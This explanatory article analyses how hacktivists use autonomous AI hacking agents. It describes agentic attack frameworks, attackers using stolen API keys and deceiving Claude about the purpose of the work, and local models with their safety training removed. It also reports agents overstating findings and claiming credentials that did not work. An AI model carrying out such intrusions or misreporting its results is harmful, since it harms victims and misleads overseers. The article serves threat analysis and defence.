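# Hacktivist groups using autonomous AI hacking agents

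## What hacktivist groups and AI hacking agents are

Hacktivists are people or groups outside government who attack computer systems for a political or ideological cause. Most work in loose groups that recruit members, announce targets and boast of results on messaging services such as Telegram. For most of their history, hacktivists have blocked websites and leaked embarrassing information, partly because few had the skill to do more. Since 2025, they have also had access to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software, and it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Agents built for hacking can do much of the work of breaking into a network, and anyone who can download a free program and has access to a capable model can run one.

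### Hacktivism, crime, espionage and terrorism

Hacktivists choose victims for what they stand for and usually want the attack to be seen, whereas cybercriminals hack for money and attack whoever seems likely to pay. The same people may do both. Dark Storm Team claimed responsibility for a large outage of the social network X in March 2025, and observers have described it as both pro-Palestinian and part of the pro-Russian scene. StealthMole's *Dark Storm Team* (2026), a threat-intelligence company's study of the group's Telegram channels, found that one persona, "GLITCH", published the attack claims and also dealt with customers who wanted to buy attacks.

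State espionage differs from hacktivism mainly in who is in control. Spies follow a government's orders and try to stay unseen, while hacktivists pick their own targets and want an audience. A front persona, which is a supposed hacktivist group that a state created or runs, is harder to classify because outsiders see the same kind of Telegram channel and slogans either way. Attribution is therefore very important. It means working out which person, group or state is behind an attack, and how sure one can be.

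Terrorism uses violence, or the threat of it, to frighten a population or coerce a government. Hacktivists mostly damage data, services and reputations, though Spanish police now suspect one group of wanting to go further. On 17 November 2026 they arrested a 51-year-old former security guard in Burgos who they believe belongs to the pro-Russian group NoName057(16). Lazzaroni (2026) reports in *Un membre du groupe de hackers prorusses NoName057(16) arrêté en Espagne* that the arrest came out of an anti-terrorism inquiry, that police found firearms and more than 5,000 cartridges, and that the authorities believe they stopped the group from setting up its first physical cell. No court has yet examined the accusations.

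Such labels also depend on who applies them. The Cyber Partisans are a Belarusian group that opposes the governments in Minsk and Moscow. In July 2026 Russia's Supreme Court declared the group an extremist organisation, as the newspaper Kommersant reported in *«Киберпартизан» осудили и по-русски, и по-белорусски* (2026). Ukraine's security services hold meetings with the group's spokesperson.

### The usual methods

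The simplest method is the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a site or service with traffic until it stops responding. The attackers never enter the victim's systems, and service normally returns when the traffic stops. *Cyber Attacks and Public Embarrassment* (Shakarian, Shakarian and Ruef, 2015) describes how the collective Anonymous organised these attacks. A video announced the campaign, and supporters downloaded a program that added their computers to the attack, which was a form of membership. Many of them may not have realised that the program didn't hide their network addresses.

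Defacement means replacing what a website or screen shows with the attackers' own message. In a hack-and-leak, the attackers steal private data and publish it to harm or embarrass its owner. Some groups also publish personal details without any obvious hack. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Pro-Russian hackers target European officials, offer rewards for personal information* that a campaign linked to NoName057(16) had published profiles of 18 European politicians, law enforcement officials and journalists, with their phone numbers, email addresses and in some cases home addresses. The hackers offered cryptocurrency for more information about the targets and their relatives.

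Hacktivists can do the most physical harm by tampering with operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps, valves and power systems. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced an indictment over attacks by Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR), a group that prosecutors say Russian military intelligence founded, funded and directed. They allege that CARR damaged the controls of drinking water systems in several states, spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons of water. They also allege that in November 2024 it attacked a meat processing plant in Los Angeles, spoiling thousands of pounds of meat and causing an ammonia leak. The defendant has pleaded not guilty.

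Such results did not take much skill. In *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the signals intelligence agency NSA found that these groups look for control screens left exposed to the internet with little protection. They attack whichever ones they find, at sites from water plants to oil wells. They often misunderstand the process they are interfering with and cannot predict what their changes will do. Most commonly, operators temporarily lost their remote view of the equipment and had to run it by hand. As of December 2025 nobody had been hurt, though the agencies warned that continued attacks could have grave physical consequences.

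The groups' own announcements are poor evidence of what they achieved. The three agencies found that pro-Russian hacktivists regularly exaggerate or invent successes, and sometimes name the wrong victim because they identify the system's owner only afterwards. In September 2026, for example, NoName057(16) claimed to have broken into a Czech boiler plant. The group did not say where the plant was or whether the break-in had affected it, Novinky.cz reported in *Proruští hackeři chtějí ztrestat Česko za podporu Ukrajiny*.

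### Two ways to organise a group

NoName057(16) is built to use large numbers of people who cannot hack. Its leaders choose the targets, and volunteers around the world download its program, DDoSia, which uses their computers in the attacks. According to the Justice Department, the group published a daily leaderboard of the volunteers who had launched the most attacks and paid the top ones in cryptocurrency. It was still recruiting this way in June 2026. *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that month that the group had launched "Patriotic Online Games" with crypto rewards for striking European targets.

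Volunteers therefore need only a computer and some enthusiasm, and make no technical decisions. A central team does the skilled work, and the FBI, CISA and NSA believe that team is part of the Russian state. They assess that NoName057(16) began as a covert project of CISM, an organisation the Kremlin had set up, ostensibly to study young people's online environment, and that CISM staff developed DDoSia, paid for the network behind it, ran Telegram channels and selected targets. If they are right, the group is a front persona whose ordinary members are genuine volunteers, which makes it hard to classify. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) reports that the European Union put the group on its cyber sanctions list on 16 November 2026 over denial-of-service attacks on critical infrastructure and election candidates.

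The Belarusian Cyber Partisans have far fewer members and carry out far more difficult operations. The group grew out of the mass protests of August 2020 against President Alexander Lukashenko's disputed re-election. It began as a handful of technology workers who, according to The Record, had to learn hacking from scratch. Most members live outside Belarus, and the group's only public face is its spokesperson, Yuliana Shemetovets. In The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*, she said the group had 30 core members and nearly 70 volunteers, all anonymous. In TRT World's *How I became the spokesperson for a secretive Belarusian ‘hacktivist’ group*, she said former police officers outside the group had helped identify serving officers, whom the Partisans then targeted with leaks.

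The Washington think tank CEPA contrasts the Partisans with Ukraine's IT Army, a decentralised force of thousands of volunteers that launches large DDoS attacks. The Partisans are centralised and quietly gather information once inside a network. But in their best-known operation, in January 2022, they infected the servers, databases and workstations of Belarusian Railway with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim meets a demand. Russian troops and artillery were then moving through Belarus ahead of the invasion of Ukraine. Criminals use ransomware to extort money, but the Partisans demanded the release of 50 political prisoners in need of medical care and an end to the Russian military presence, bne IntelliNews reported. They got neither but still considered the operation a success. The following year they leaked 40,000 appeals in an operation against the Belarusian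 KGB. Shemetovets told Euromaidan Press that the leak affected dozens of foreign agents whom the KGB had recruited.

Most of what outsiders know about the Partisans comes from the group itself, so its membership figures and claims about the effects of its attacks deserve some caution. Still, the two groups clearly differ. NoName057(16) has many volunteers but little use for them beyond flooding websites with traffic. The Partisans have people who can carry out an intrusion, but only a few dozen, and they had to teach themselves. An AI agent that could do skilled work would make up for NoName057(16)'s lack of expertise and the Partisans' small number of skilled hackers.

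### The stages of an intrusion

Every method above except flooding normally requires some access to the victim's systems. Security specialists divide the process of getting and using that access into stages. Many of them, including the three US agencies, rely on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

In simplified form, an intrusion begins with reconnaissance, when the attackers find out what systems the target has and which of them they can reach. They then gain initial access, for instance through a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. The first machine is rarely the one that matters, so they acquire greater privileges, move to other machines and try to make sure they can return. They search for what they came for, then copy data out (exfiltration), lock files or change equipment settings. The attacks on exposed control screens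 were easy because the first machine the attackers reached already ran the pumps, so they could skip most of these steps.

Software has automated individual stages of an intrusion for decades. A scanner can check thousands of addresses without help, and a worm can copy itself from machine to machine by a fixed rule. Neither can deal with a result its programmer did not foresee. A person had to judge whether the output mattered and think of something else to try. Much of an intruder's skill lay in those decisions, many of which language models can now make.

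### How an agentic offensive framework works

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs software that turns the text into commands, runs them and returns the results. CISA calls such software, which lets language models plan and run the stages of an intrusion, an agentic offensive framework.

*FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how an AI hacking agent works. The operator sets a goal, and the system splits it into steps. It runs the tools for a step, reads the output and chooses the next step, and it can do this against many targets at once. If a step fails, the model may try a variation, abandon that approach or follow up something else it found along the way. The cycle repeats until the system reaches the goal or has nothing left to try.

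ARTEX, which a pseudonymous developer published on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, shows how the parts work together. Cisco Talos explain in *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) that a planner agent breaks the operator's objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. All the agents write to a shared record of the systems found, their weaknesses and the progress so far. The record matters because a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, and one worker may need what another has learned about a different machine. The developer intended ARTEX for authorised security testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack it and report the weaknesses. Attackers adopted it within weeks, and copies kept spreading after the GitHub version was taken down in October.

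CISA has named four other frameworks besides ARTEX: Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. PentAGI has a web page that shows the operator a live diagram of the attack, while HexStrike plugs into AI programs that people already use, including coding assistants. Hephaestus, another tool that Cisco Talos has studied, receives commands over Telegram, which hacktivists already use. Hacktivists could use ARTEX too, but so far Talos and other investigators have found it used mostly by financially motivated criminals and groups with links to China.

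US government documents may refer to AI as "super intelligence" (SI), because President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change existing legal definitions (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Some agencies still write AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI warns of "SI-enabled" campaigns, meaning those that use ARTEX and similar frameworks.

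The model and the framework in an AI hacking tool are separate products, usually from different makers. The ARTEX framework, for example, works with various language models. An operator can keep the framework and change the model, and the framework will perform better or worse depending on the model. Many models run on their developer's computers, and a framework connects to them with an API key, a secret code that lets software use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense. The developer can monitor that traffic and cut it off. It can also restrict a model's strongest cyber abilities to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, an arrangement known as trusted access. But anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run it without the developer's supervision. The developer's controls also don't cover the framework, which is ordinary code that people can copy.

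### Degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" covers a wide range of arrangements, and treating them as one causes much confusion about AI hacking. The table shows four points along the range.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Answers questions, explains errors, drafts code | Runs every tool and makes every decision |
| Assistant with tools | Runs tools and proposes the next action | Approves each action |
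| Supervised agent | Plans and carries out whole stages | Picks the target, watches, steps in when needed |
| Unattended agent | Works from reconnaissance to the final result | Picks the target and goal, then leaves it to run |

An AI that only advises helps most by filling gaps in a person's knowledge. The person still has to carry out the attacks, which limits how many targets they can attack in a day. Further down the table, the AI carries out more of the attack itself, so the human time required no longer grows in proportion to the number of targets. The operator also needs to understand less about the attack, which matters for groups like those that tampered with water systems without knowing what the settings did.

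Most known campaigns seem to belong in the third row. The Hacker News reports that humans still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far. How closely they oversaw them is harder to establish, but ARTEX needs relatively little input once a task has begun, which suggests that some operators check in only occasionally. The clearest case near the bottom of the table is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes it as near-autonomous and reports that, in about four days, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. Tenable sells protection against such attacks, but Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed this one. "Near-autonomous" is a loose description because it doesn't specify how often a person stepped in or whether the attack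 would have failed without that help.

The political part of hacktivism is deciding whom to attack and why, and a human still does that even when the agent runs unattended in this sense.

### Attempts, success and harm

The disagreements about what these agents change are easier to follow with a simple piece of arithmetic. It is an illustration and not an established model of risk:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

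Suppose a group makes 1,000 attempts in a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs its victim $10,000 on average. The expected harm is $200,000. Ten times as many attempts would raise it to $2 million, and so would ten times the harm per success. But the two outcomes would look very different to a defender, because in the first 200 organisations lose an average of $10,000 each, and in the second 20 organisations lose an average of $100,000 each. Because the factors multiply, doubling all three makes the expected harm eight times as large.

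An intrusion can fail at any stage, so an attacker's chance of success depends on getting through all of them. If there are five stages and the attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% per stage it is about 77%, and at 50% only about 3%. One weak stage can make success unlikely. An attacker with a 95% chance at each of four stages but a 10% chance at the fifth will succeed about 8% of the time. An agent that helped with just the fifth stage would make more difference than one that improved the attacker's odds at the other four. Real stages are not independent, so these figures show only the general pattern.

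The factors in the formula affect each other. For example, a group that attacks ten times as many organisations may run out of easy targets, which would lower its success rate. An average can also hide the cases that matter most, and there is no obvious way to measure a thousand defaced websites and one ammonia leak in an occupied factory on the same scale.

The uplift from AI agents is what an attacker achieves with them beyond what the same attacker would achieve without them. Researchers can measure some of this in a cyber range, a simulated network where they can safely test how capable an attacker or agent is. A range is suited to measuring an attack's chance of success, but it helps little in predicting how many attacks a group of angry volunteers will launch or what happens when one reaches a real water plant.

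There are three rival views of how AI agents will change hacktivism. The first is that agents will turn hacktivists into serious intruders who are more likely to breach well-defended targets and do more harm when they succeed. The second is that agents will mainly let hacktivists make more attempts against the same poorly protected systems, with much the same results. The third is that states will gain most, because they have skilled people to direct the agents and can pass off the attacks as the work of activists.

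## The case that agents turn hacktivists into serious intruders

The fullest statement of the first view is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by the threat intelligence team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The report covers misuse of Claude that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It says AI is "turning low-level 'hacktivists' into advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled attackers, usually working for a state, who get into chosen networks and stay there. In the trade press, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) repeated the claim without qualification, saying that state hackers had lost their skill advantage over lone criminals.

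If the team is right, a group that now knocks websites offline for an afternoon could empty the databases behind them instead.

### The argument from scarce skilled labour

The argument starts from Anthropic's account that cyber operations used to be limited by a shortage of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and of people skilled enough to use them. Hacktivists fit this description well, since NoName057(16) and the Cyber Partisans are both short of skilled people.

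The next step in the argument is that agents now do work that used to require scarce, skilled people. Anthropic says attackers hand reconnaissance, exploitation, tool building and the sorting of stolen data to AI models, which work quickly and in parallel. Its examples come mostly from criminals and spies. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. A Chinese-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, used Claude to search around the clock for unknown flaws in network equipment. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. If even a few of those were real, agents are easing the shortage of exploits as well as the shortage of skilled people.

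The tools are also within a hacktivist's reach. Several of the operations Anthropic describes ran on public frameworks such as PentAGI or on modified copies of them. A capable model normally costs money and requires an account, but attackers get around both with stolen API keys. A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense. The activity then appears to come from the owner, a paying customer, which weakens the developer's controls.

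Anthropic advises defenders to assume that any attacker who wants these capabilities can have them, and argues that intent now separates small groups from states more than sophistication does. Hacktivists have always had intent, so if they lacked only skill, they stand to gain more from agents than almost anyone.

The argument is weakest in its first step, that a lack of skill holds hacktivists back, and its last, that motivated people will take up the tools. The risk of prison also holds hacktivists back, and an agent does not remove it. Some may never have wanted more than publicity, which they can get easily by blocking a website. Only one of the six groups that Anthropic describes in its section on cyber operations is hacktivist, so the claim about hacktivists rests heavily on that one case.

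### One hacktivist and 42 targets

Anthropic calls the hacktivist GTG-50029. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its internal label for people it has seen abusing AI. GTG-50029 was one French speaker who, in spring 2026, used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist had built a tool to find keys that their owners had left exposed, and spread the work across them to blend in with the owners' use.

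Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14, or one in three. That is a high rate for one person working against dozens of organisations, although internal access is only one stage of an intrusion.

The hacktivist did much more than flood websites with traffic. They broke into at least four sites through a flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, that had not been publicly documented before. In one session, they used Claude to write the exploit, build a test copy of the software and fix the errors. On one victim's site, they left a hidden way back in, collected the passwords that people typed, and tampered with the backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. On a media outlet's site, they inserted a script that profiled the browsers of thousands of readers, and searched among those readers for the accounts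 of editorial staff. People normally associate this kind of patience, and the wish to keep access after a clean-up, with the term "advanced persistent threat".

The largest single loss Anthropic describes came from a platform that political parties use to manage their campaigns. Agents used an exposed search function to extract about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. In total, the hacktivist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases. The databases held details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, data from a payment provider, and student application records, some of them belonging to minors. The students were probably not the intended targets. Software suppliers store many customers' data together, so an attacker who breaks into one also takes the records of people they weren't targeting.

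The hacktivist then built a search engine for the material and published it on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from justice system breaches, and it matched data from older leaks with the newly stolen files. The hacktivist also posted separate archives for each victim on a leak site.

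Anthropic doesn't name the movement or the victims, but a French press investigation appears to describe the same case. Paquette (2026), in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, reports that a hacker used Claude and at least one Chinese AI to collect and sort the personal data of thousands of people linked to a French political party or to the magazine *Frontières*. The search engine's name also suggests French far-right targets, since it contains a French slang word for far-right activists.

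The search engine matters more to the question of harm than any of the break-ins. In an ordinary hack-and-leak, the attackers publish a large set of files, and most of the people named in them are protected because the files are tedious to read. With a search engine, a neighbour or employer can find someone in seconds, and nobody can withdraw the information afterwards. Building the site took software engineering and a lot of data cleaning, which is the kind of work agents do. However, much of the material came from earlier breaches by other people, so part of the harm required no new intrusion. Anthropic does not report how many people used the site or whether anyone was harmed through it.

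The hacktivist chose the political cause, aimed the agents at particular victims, went after the newsroom staff and decided to publish. A framework managed several agents, which explored targets before and after login, read code for flaws and checked findings from other AI models. Anthropic places the campaign among the most autonomous it saw, in which agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days with minimal supervision. It also notes that people in all these operations kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including choosing targets and reviewing results. Anthropic doesn't report how often the hacktivist corrected an agent or rescued a failing attack, so it is hard to say whether the agents could have managed without an expert at hand.

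### From a state campaign to one activist

Anthropic also argues that hacktivists and criminals now use a method it first documented in a state operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators deceived the model about the purpose of the work for long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

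The framework broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and gave approval before the agents moved from exploring a network to attacking it, used stolen passwords to go further in, or took data out.

The company's examples show how much labour this saved. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes. If ten minutes of attention is enough for four hours of agent work, one operator could in principle supervise 24 such jobs at once. The real number would be lower, because several jobs might need approval at the same time and some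 would go wrong. Still, a ratio near this would let one person do what used to take a team.

GTG-1002 also relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source programs for security testing, and its own engineering work was mainly connecting them to the model. Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that groups with less experience and fewer resources might now be able to carry out large attacks of this kind, and predicted that the techniques would spread.

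The claim holds on timing, since GTG-50029 was active six to nine months after Anthropic detected the state campaign. There is also a plausible mechanism. GTG-1002 had to build its own software to connect a model to standard hacking tools, but public frameworks such as PentAGI now provide this, and Anthropic lists GTG-50029 among the attackers who used such frameworks. The hacktivist also seems to have supervised the agents less closely than the state operators did.

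The hacktivist may not have learned from the state. In June 2025, Anthropic caught a criminal who had directed Claude through intrusions step by step, so people outside government were moving toward AI-run intrusions before GTG-1002 came to light. Better models and free frameworks became available to everyone at about the same time, and several kinds of attacker may have arrived at similar methods independently. Watching state hackers may therefore not give forecasters much warning of what activists will do next.

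The two campaigns also had different targets. GTG-1002 broke into major technology companies and government agencies, while GTG-50029 broke into websites, a campaign platform and a media outlet, few of which are likely to have had security teams as large. The hacktivist worked in the same way as the state group and may have had a higher success rate, but against easier targets. There is therefore much stronger evidence that an individual can organise an attack as a state does than that an individual can break into the same kinds of targets.

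### BOSSAI: a small operator with weaker models

In a third campaign, the attacker could not get a leading model to carry out the work. *BOSSAI*, an investigation published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes a network of 12 AI agents that attacked hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. The evidence is unusually direct because the researchers found the attacker's server. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's commands and the victims' data, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026).

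The agents collected data or accessed systems at only about ten organisations. In Taiwan they took emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, with times, types of response and street-level locations. In Thailand they identified 489 possible targets at 45 institutions and got data from three universities. Other attacks failed. In one, an agent's scanning tool reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre that didn't exist. If the "hundreds" of targets numbered 300, the success rate was about 3%, or a tenth of GTG-50029's.

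The models probably explain some of the difference. Commercial models helped the operator build infrastructure but repeatedly refused to help with attacks, so the attacking agents ran almost entirely on local models with their safety training removed. Acronis found that these models were less effective and lacked computing power. The agents made frequent mistakes and produced more output than the operator could handle. He had told them not to bother him, and they passed over a Honduran military base because they decided it was outside their task. They also could not communicate with each other, so he copied output from one to another by hand. This copying, together with checking their work, replaced much of the labour the agents were supposed to save.

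When Acronis published, the motive was unclear, and the researchers presumed that the operator wanted money. 張 (2026), in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體*, has since reported that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau suspects three men of using BOSSAI since April 2026 to steal ambulance dispatch data and sell it to funeral businesses, which could then reach newly bereaved families before their competitors did. 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, adds that the funeral operator in the case had also bought second-hand radios programmed with the fire service's channels, which let him listen to ambulance calls directly. He could therefore get the same information without the agents.

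A court has ordered two of the three alleged hackers detained, and the third is on bail. None has been convicted. Acronis was highly confident that one person in Hualien ran the whole system, which doesn't fit neatly with three suspects, although the others may have had different roles. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) notes that nothing yet ties the three men to every attack in Acronis's account. If the accusations are correct, BOSSAI was a commercial crime, not hacktivism. It is useful here only as evidence of what a very small operation can do with agents.

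| | GTG-1002 | GTG-50029 | BOSSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | One French-speaking hacktivist | One operator according to Acronis; Taiwan suspects three |
| Time | Detected September 2025 | Spring 2026 | From April 2026, according to Taiwan's authorities |
| Targets | About 30 | 42 tracked | Hundreds |
| Successful break-ins or data thefts | A handful | At least 14 | About 10 |
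| Models used in the attacks | Claude | Claude on stolen keys, and apparently a Chinese model | Almost entirely local models without safety training |
| Purpose | Intelligence | Exposing political opponents | Allegedly, selling data to funeral businesses |

The success rates in the table are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's figure covers the 42 targets it tracked, and the hacktivist may have tried and abandoned others. Acronis's count includes organisations that the agents were only aimed at, which makes BOSSAI's rate look worse. Even so, the contrast suggests that access to a leading model makes a large difference, and that the case for agents turning hacktivists into serious intruders is stronger for those who can steal keys than for those limited to models that run on their own machines. Local models are improving, so that gap may not last.

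### How much weight the case reports can bear

Almost everything known about GTG-50029 comes from Anthropic, whose model the hacktivist used. Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant and from the belief that its models are powerful, but it also has reason to play down how much its product contributed to exposing people's political opinions. For example, it stresses that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. That is reassuring about those models' safeguards, but it also means the hacktivist did all this with less capable ones.

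Anthropic also has evidence that nobody else has, because it can see the attacker's instructions and the model's work. But it acknowledged in the GTG-1002 case that it could see only how the attackers used Claude. If Paquette is right about the Chinese AI, part of the French campaign took place where Anthropic couldn't see it. Models also misreport their own results. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator who reads an agent's records therefore has to check which break-ins really happened. Anthropic does not explain how it confirmed the 14 break-ins at GTG-50029's targets, and the upper figure in its estimate of the stolen data is more than double the lower.

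Some outside evidence supports the general claim that one person with agents can do a lot of damage. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found that an unknown attacker had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026) covers Gambit's fuller report from April, which used recovered forensic material and described a single attacker who hit nine agencies and used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 throughout the operation. Gambit is a security company and gains from alarming findings too, but it didn't make either model and worked from different evidence. Nobody has shown that the attacker had a political cause,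 so the case supports Anthropic's argument about individuals more than its argument about hacktivists.

Selection is a harder problem, because the case shows that such a campaign can happen but not how often. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. It would have published much the same case study whether ten hacktivists or 500 had tried something like this in 2026, as long as one succeeded on GTG-50029's scale. If ten had tried, agents would be transforming hacktivism, but if 500 had, agents would rarely help hacktivists this much. Anthropic's cases could also understate how often hacktivists succeed, because a developer doesn't see those who use open-weight models and may miss the careful ones who use its own.

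There is also no good baseline to compare it with. Political parties lose data in other attacks. Boero (2026) reports in *Le Rassemblement national avoue avoir subi une cyberattaque* that France's National Rally confirmed a breach of its membership system in November 2026, after a hacker published 150,000 records presented as its members'. Without separate counts of such thefts with and without agents, nobody can tell how far GTG-50029 stands out from what hacktivists were already doing.

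The most serious gap in the evidence is that Anthropic did not observe what the hacktivist could do without AI, so it could not measure how much the agents added. If the same person would have broken into ten of the 42 targets without AI, the agents account for only four of the 14 successes, rather than all 14. Anthropic's judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an informed opinion, not a measurement. Controlled tests, in which people attempt the same tasks with and without AI, can come closer to measuring the difference.

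The little that is known suggests caution about the word "low-level". GTG-50029 had a purpose-built tool for finding keys, exploited an undocumented flaw and had the idea of tampering with the backups. Claude may have suggested or written all of it, or an experienced programmer may have known exactly what to ask for. The small operators whose backgrounds are public already had technical experience. Two members of GTG-10007 were computing students, and one of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The three men whom Taiwan suspects of running BOSSAI had backgrounds in information technology, according to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026). These cases are better evidence that agents let one technically trained person do the work of several than that they let an untrained volunteer do the work of an expert. That would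 still be a large change for a group like the Cyber Partisans, but it would help NoName057(16)'s volunteers much less.

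## The case that agents speed up hacktivism more than they worsen its harm

GTG-50029 was one unusually determined hacktivist, and most hacktivists have never tried anything similar. People who doubt that agents will turn hacktivists into serious intruders point out that most want attention, which they can get easily by blocking or defacing a website. Few keep going for long, and the effects of their attacks usually pass within hours or days. Agents mostly repeat known techniques, which ordinary security stops. On this view, hacktivists with agents will make many more attempts, but each attempt will be about as likely to succeed as before, and each success will do about as much harm.

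The argument applies even to highly capable agents. An agent could be excellent at breaking into networks and still add little harm if the person directing it only wants a screenshot to post on Telegram.

### What hacktivists did in two wars

War should bring out the most serious hacktivism because it gives people a strong motive and a clear enemy. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some commentators predicted that volunteer hackers would change the course of the conflict. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) tested that prediction in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, using data from January to June 2022. They gathered reports of defacements from five online archives where attackers post their own results, and kept 274,963 after removing duplicates and reports they could not confirm. To count DDoS attacks, they used about 50 honeypots (decoy machines that attackers mistake for servers they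 can misuse), which recorded 1.7 million attacks. They also followed the Telegram channel of the IT Army of Ukraine and interviewed two defacers.

Attackers responded within hours of the invasion, and that day Russian sites' share of the world's recorded defacements jumped from 0.6% to 14.5%. But only 11 people were responsible, and one of them carried out 178 of the day's 209 defacements. The surge in defacements lasted about two weeks and the surge in DDoS attacks about a month. The interviews suggested that defacers had run out of targets and lost interest. Many had never been very interested in the war, and nearly half of the defacements of Russian and Ukrainian sites were just for amusement or reputation.

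The IT Army kept its audience somewhat better. Its channel had more than 300,000 members at first and still had about 200,000 in early 2023. Attackers seldom defaced the targets it promoted, though they flooded some with traffic.

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2025), in *Yet Another Diminishing Spark*, repeated the analysis for the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. Defacements of Israeli sites again began within hours, and the effect was statistically large (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the researchers count 0.14 or more as large). It also faded in the same way. Of the 439 people who defaced Israeli sites, only about five were still active after three weeks. Most victims were businesses, and the few notable ones included a subdomain of the Israeli military's website.

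| | Russia and Ukraine | Israel and Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | January to June 2022 | August 2023 to January 2024 |
| Defacements | 4,340 of Russian sites, 1,559 of Ukrainian sites | 1,791 of Israeli sites, 25 of Palestinian sites |
| Share carried out by the ten most active attackers | 54% against Russia, 40% against Ukraine | 56% |
| Defacements with a message taking a side in the war | About 7% | About 31% |
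| DDoS attacks a day during the surge | About 600 | About 30 to 40 against Palestinian targets, with a peak of over 60 |

These studies are good evidence about crowds of unskilled volunteers but much weaker evidence about hacktivism as a whole. The archives contain only the attacks that attackers chose to report, and skilled attackers may prefer not to advertise. The honeypots miss any traffic that volunteers send straight from their own computers. Most importantly, Vu and colleagues deliberately left leaks, malware and ransomware out of the 2022 study. The Cyber Partisans attacked Belarusian Railway during the months the study covered, but its figures don't reflect that attack.

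Organised groups also last longer than crowds. NoName057(16) was still recruiting in 2026, four years after the invasion. "People get bored" is therefore a fair description of the volunteers who turn up when a war starts, but not of the groups that governments now put under sanctions.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reached a similar result about effects using broader data. Its *Threat Landscape 2025* covered 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. Hacktivists accounted for nearly 80% of them, mostly through DDoS attacks, and only 2% of the hacktivist incidents disrupted a service. The 2% figure is the most useful single number for the sceptical view because it covers established groups as well as casual volunteers. However, it leaves out harm that involves no disruption, such as when an attacker copies a membership list and publishes it.

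### Attacks on physical equipment

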